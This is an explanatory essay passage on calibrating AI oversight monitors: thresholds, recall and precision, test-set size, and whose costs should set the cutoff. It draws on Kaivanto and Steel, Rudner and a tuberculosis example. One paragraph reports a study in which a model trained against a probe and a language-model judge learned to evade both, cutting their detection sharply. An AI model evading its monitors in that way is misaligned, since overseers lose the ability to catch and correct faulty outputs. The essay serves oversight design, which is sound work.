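A team that tests its monitor on a fixed set of labelled items can publish d′ and c with every release, along with the c that would be optimal given the expected base rate and the team's stated weights for misses and false alarms.

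Suppose a new version of the example monitor has a d′ of 3.2 instead of 3, and c has risen from 1.17 to 1.40. It discriminates better and its precision has risen from 62% to 81%, so the release looks like an improvement, but recall has dropped from 63% to 58%. If misses and false alarms are as harmful as before, c should have fallen to 1.09, which would have raised recall to 69%. If the people approving the release had all three numbers, they would see that the threshold had moved in the wrong direction.

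The test set must be large enough to show such a change. With 500 bad and 10,000 benign items, c is accurate to within about 0.08. With only 52 bad items, as in Anthropic's test of its Claude Code monitor, c would be accurate to within about 0.18.

Test sets also become outdated, sometimes because training against the monitor changes the model's outputs. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies while a probe penalised invented facts. The probe had caught 68% of bad biographies in earlier data, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training. In the coding task, a language-model judge lost 43% of its accuracy as the model learned to evade it. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same outputs, so replacing the judge would not have solved the problem.

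A team can keep the old test set, add a new one at each release, and run both the old and new monitors on each set. The team can then see the effect of changing the monitor by comparing both monitors on the same set, and the effect of changing the items by comparing one monitor's results across the two sets.

A change in c should require approval from someone with the authority to refuse it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into people who correct single outputs, developers who retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. Developers are responsible for retraining, but they should not be the only ones to approve its effect on misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A reviewer who answers for missed cases but has no say over the threshold is in that position.

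### Whose costs should count?

C_saved, the stated cost of a miss, may be little more than a guess. For the example monitor, the best recall would be 53% if C_saved were halved and 72% if it were doubled. Keeping the original cutoff would lose about 14% of the achievable value if the true cost were half the guess, and less than 5% if it were double. A rough estimate is therefore useful, but an error by a factor of 100 would lose far more of that value.

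Setting a threshold involves a guess about how bad each kind of error is, even when nobody states it. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a threshold to the values that would justify it. Researchers in many fields accept a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. With a d′ of 2 and ten false hypotheses for every true one, that limit is best only if a false positive is about a third as bad as a false negative. Kaivanto and Steel call such values implicit because they would justify the threshold whether or not the researchers who use it ever considered them.

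Kaivanto and Steel start from an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953. Evidence is never conclusive, so accepting a claim requires judging how much uncertainty to tolerate, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory to calculate where someone who accepts this argument should set the threshold. They do not defend the argument against its critics.

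Values alone cannot determine the threshold, because the best threshold also depends on how common the condition is. Consider a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1, used in two places with the same relative weights on missed cases and false alarms. In the United States, the best threshold catches about 14% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. In the Lusaka province of Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common, the best threshold catches 96% of cases and wrongly flags 78% of healthy people. Applying the general population's threshold to a high-risk group, such as prisoners, can amount to placing a lower value on their lives. Similarly, a company that uses one threshold for all its AI agents gives less protection to the people affected by the most error-prone agents.

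The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner that scientists should only report probabilities and let others act on them. A monitor trained with a proper scoring rule comes close to this, but somebody still has to choose a cutoff before the system can block an action or call a reviewer.

Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a medical threshold should reflect the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the national health system, and leave the answer to moral philosophy. An oversight model's errors also affect different groups. The company pays for reviewers and hears from users when the monitor interrupts them, while a missed data leak may harm people who have never used the product. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to set the threshold too high. Its engineers can show which combinations of recall and false alarms are possible, but the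 people whom misses could harm, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in which combination the company chooses.
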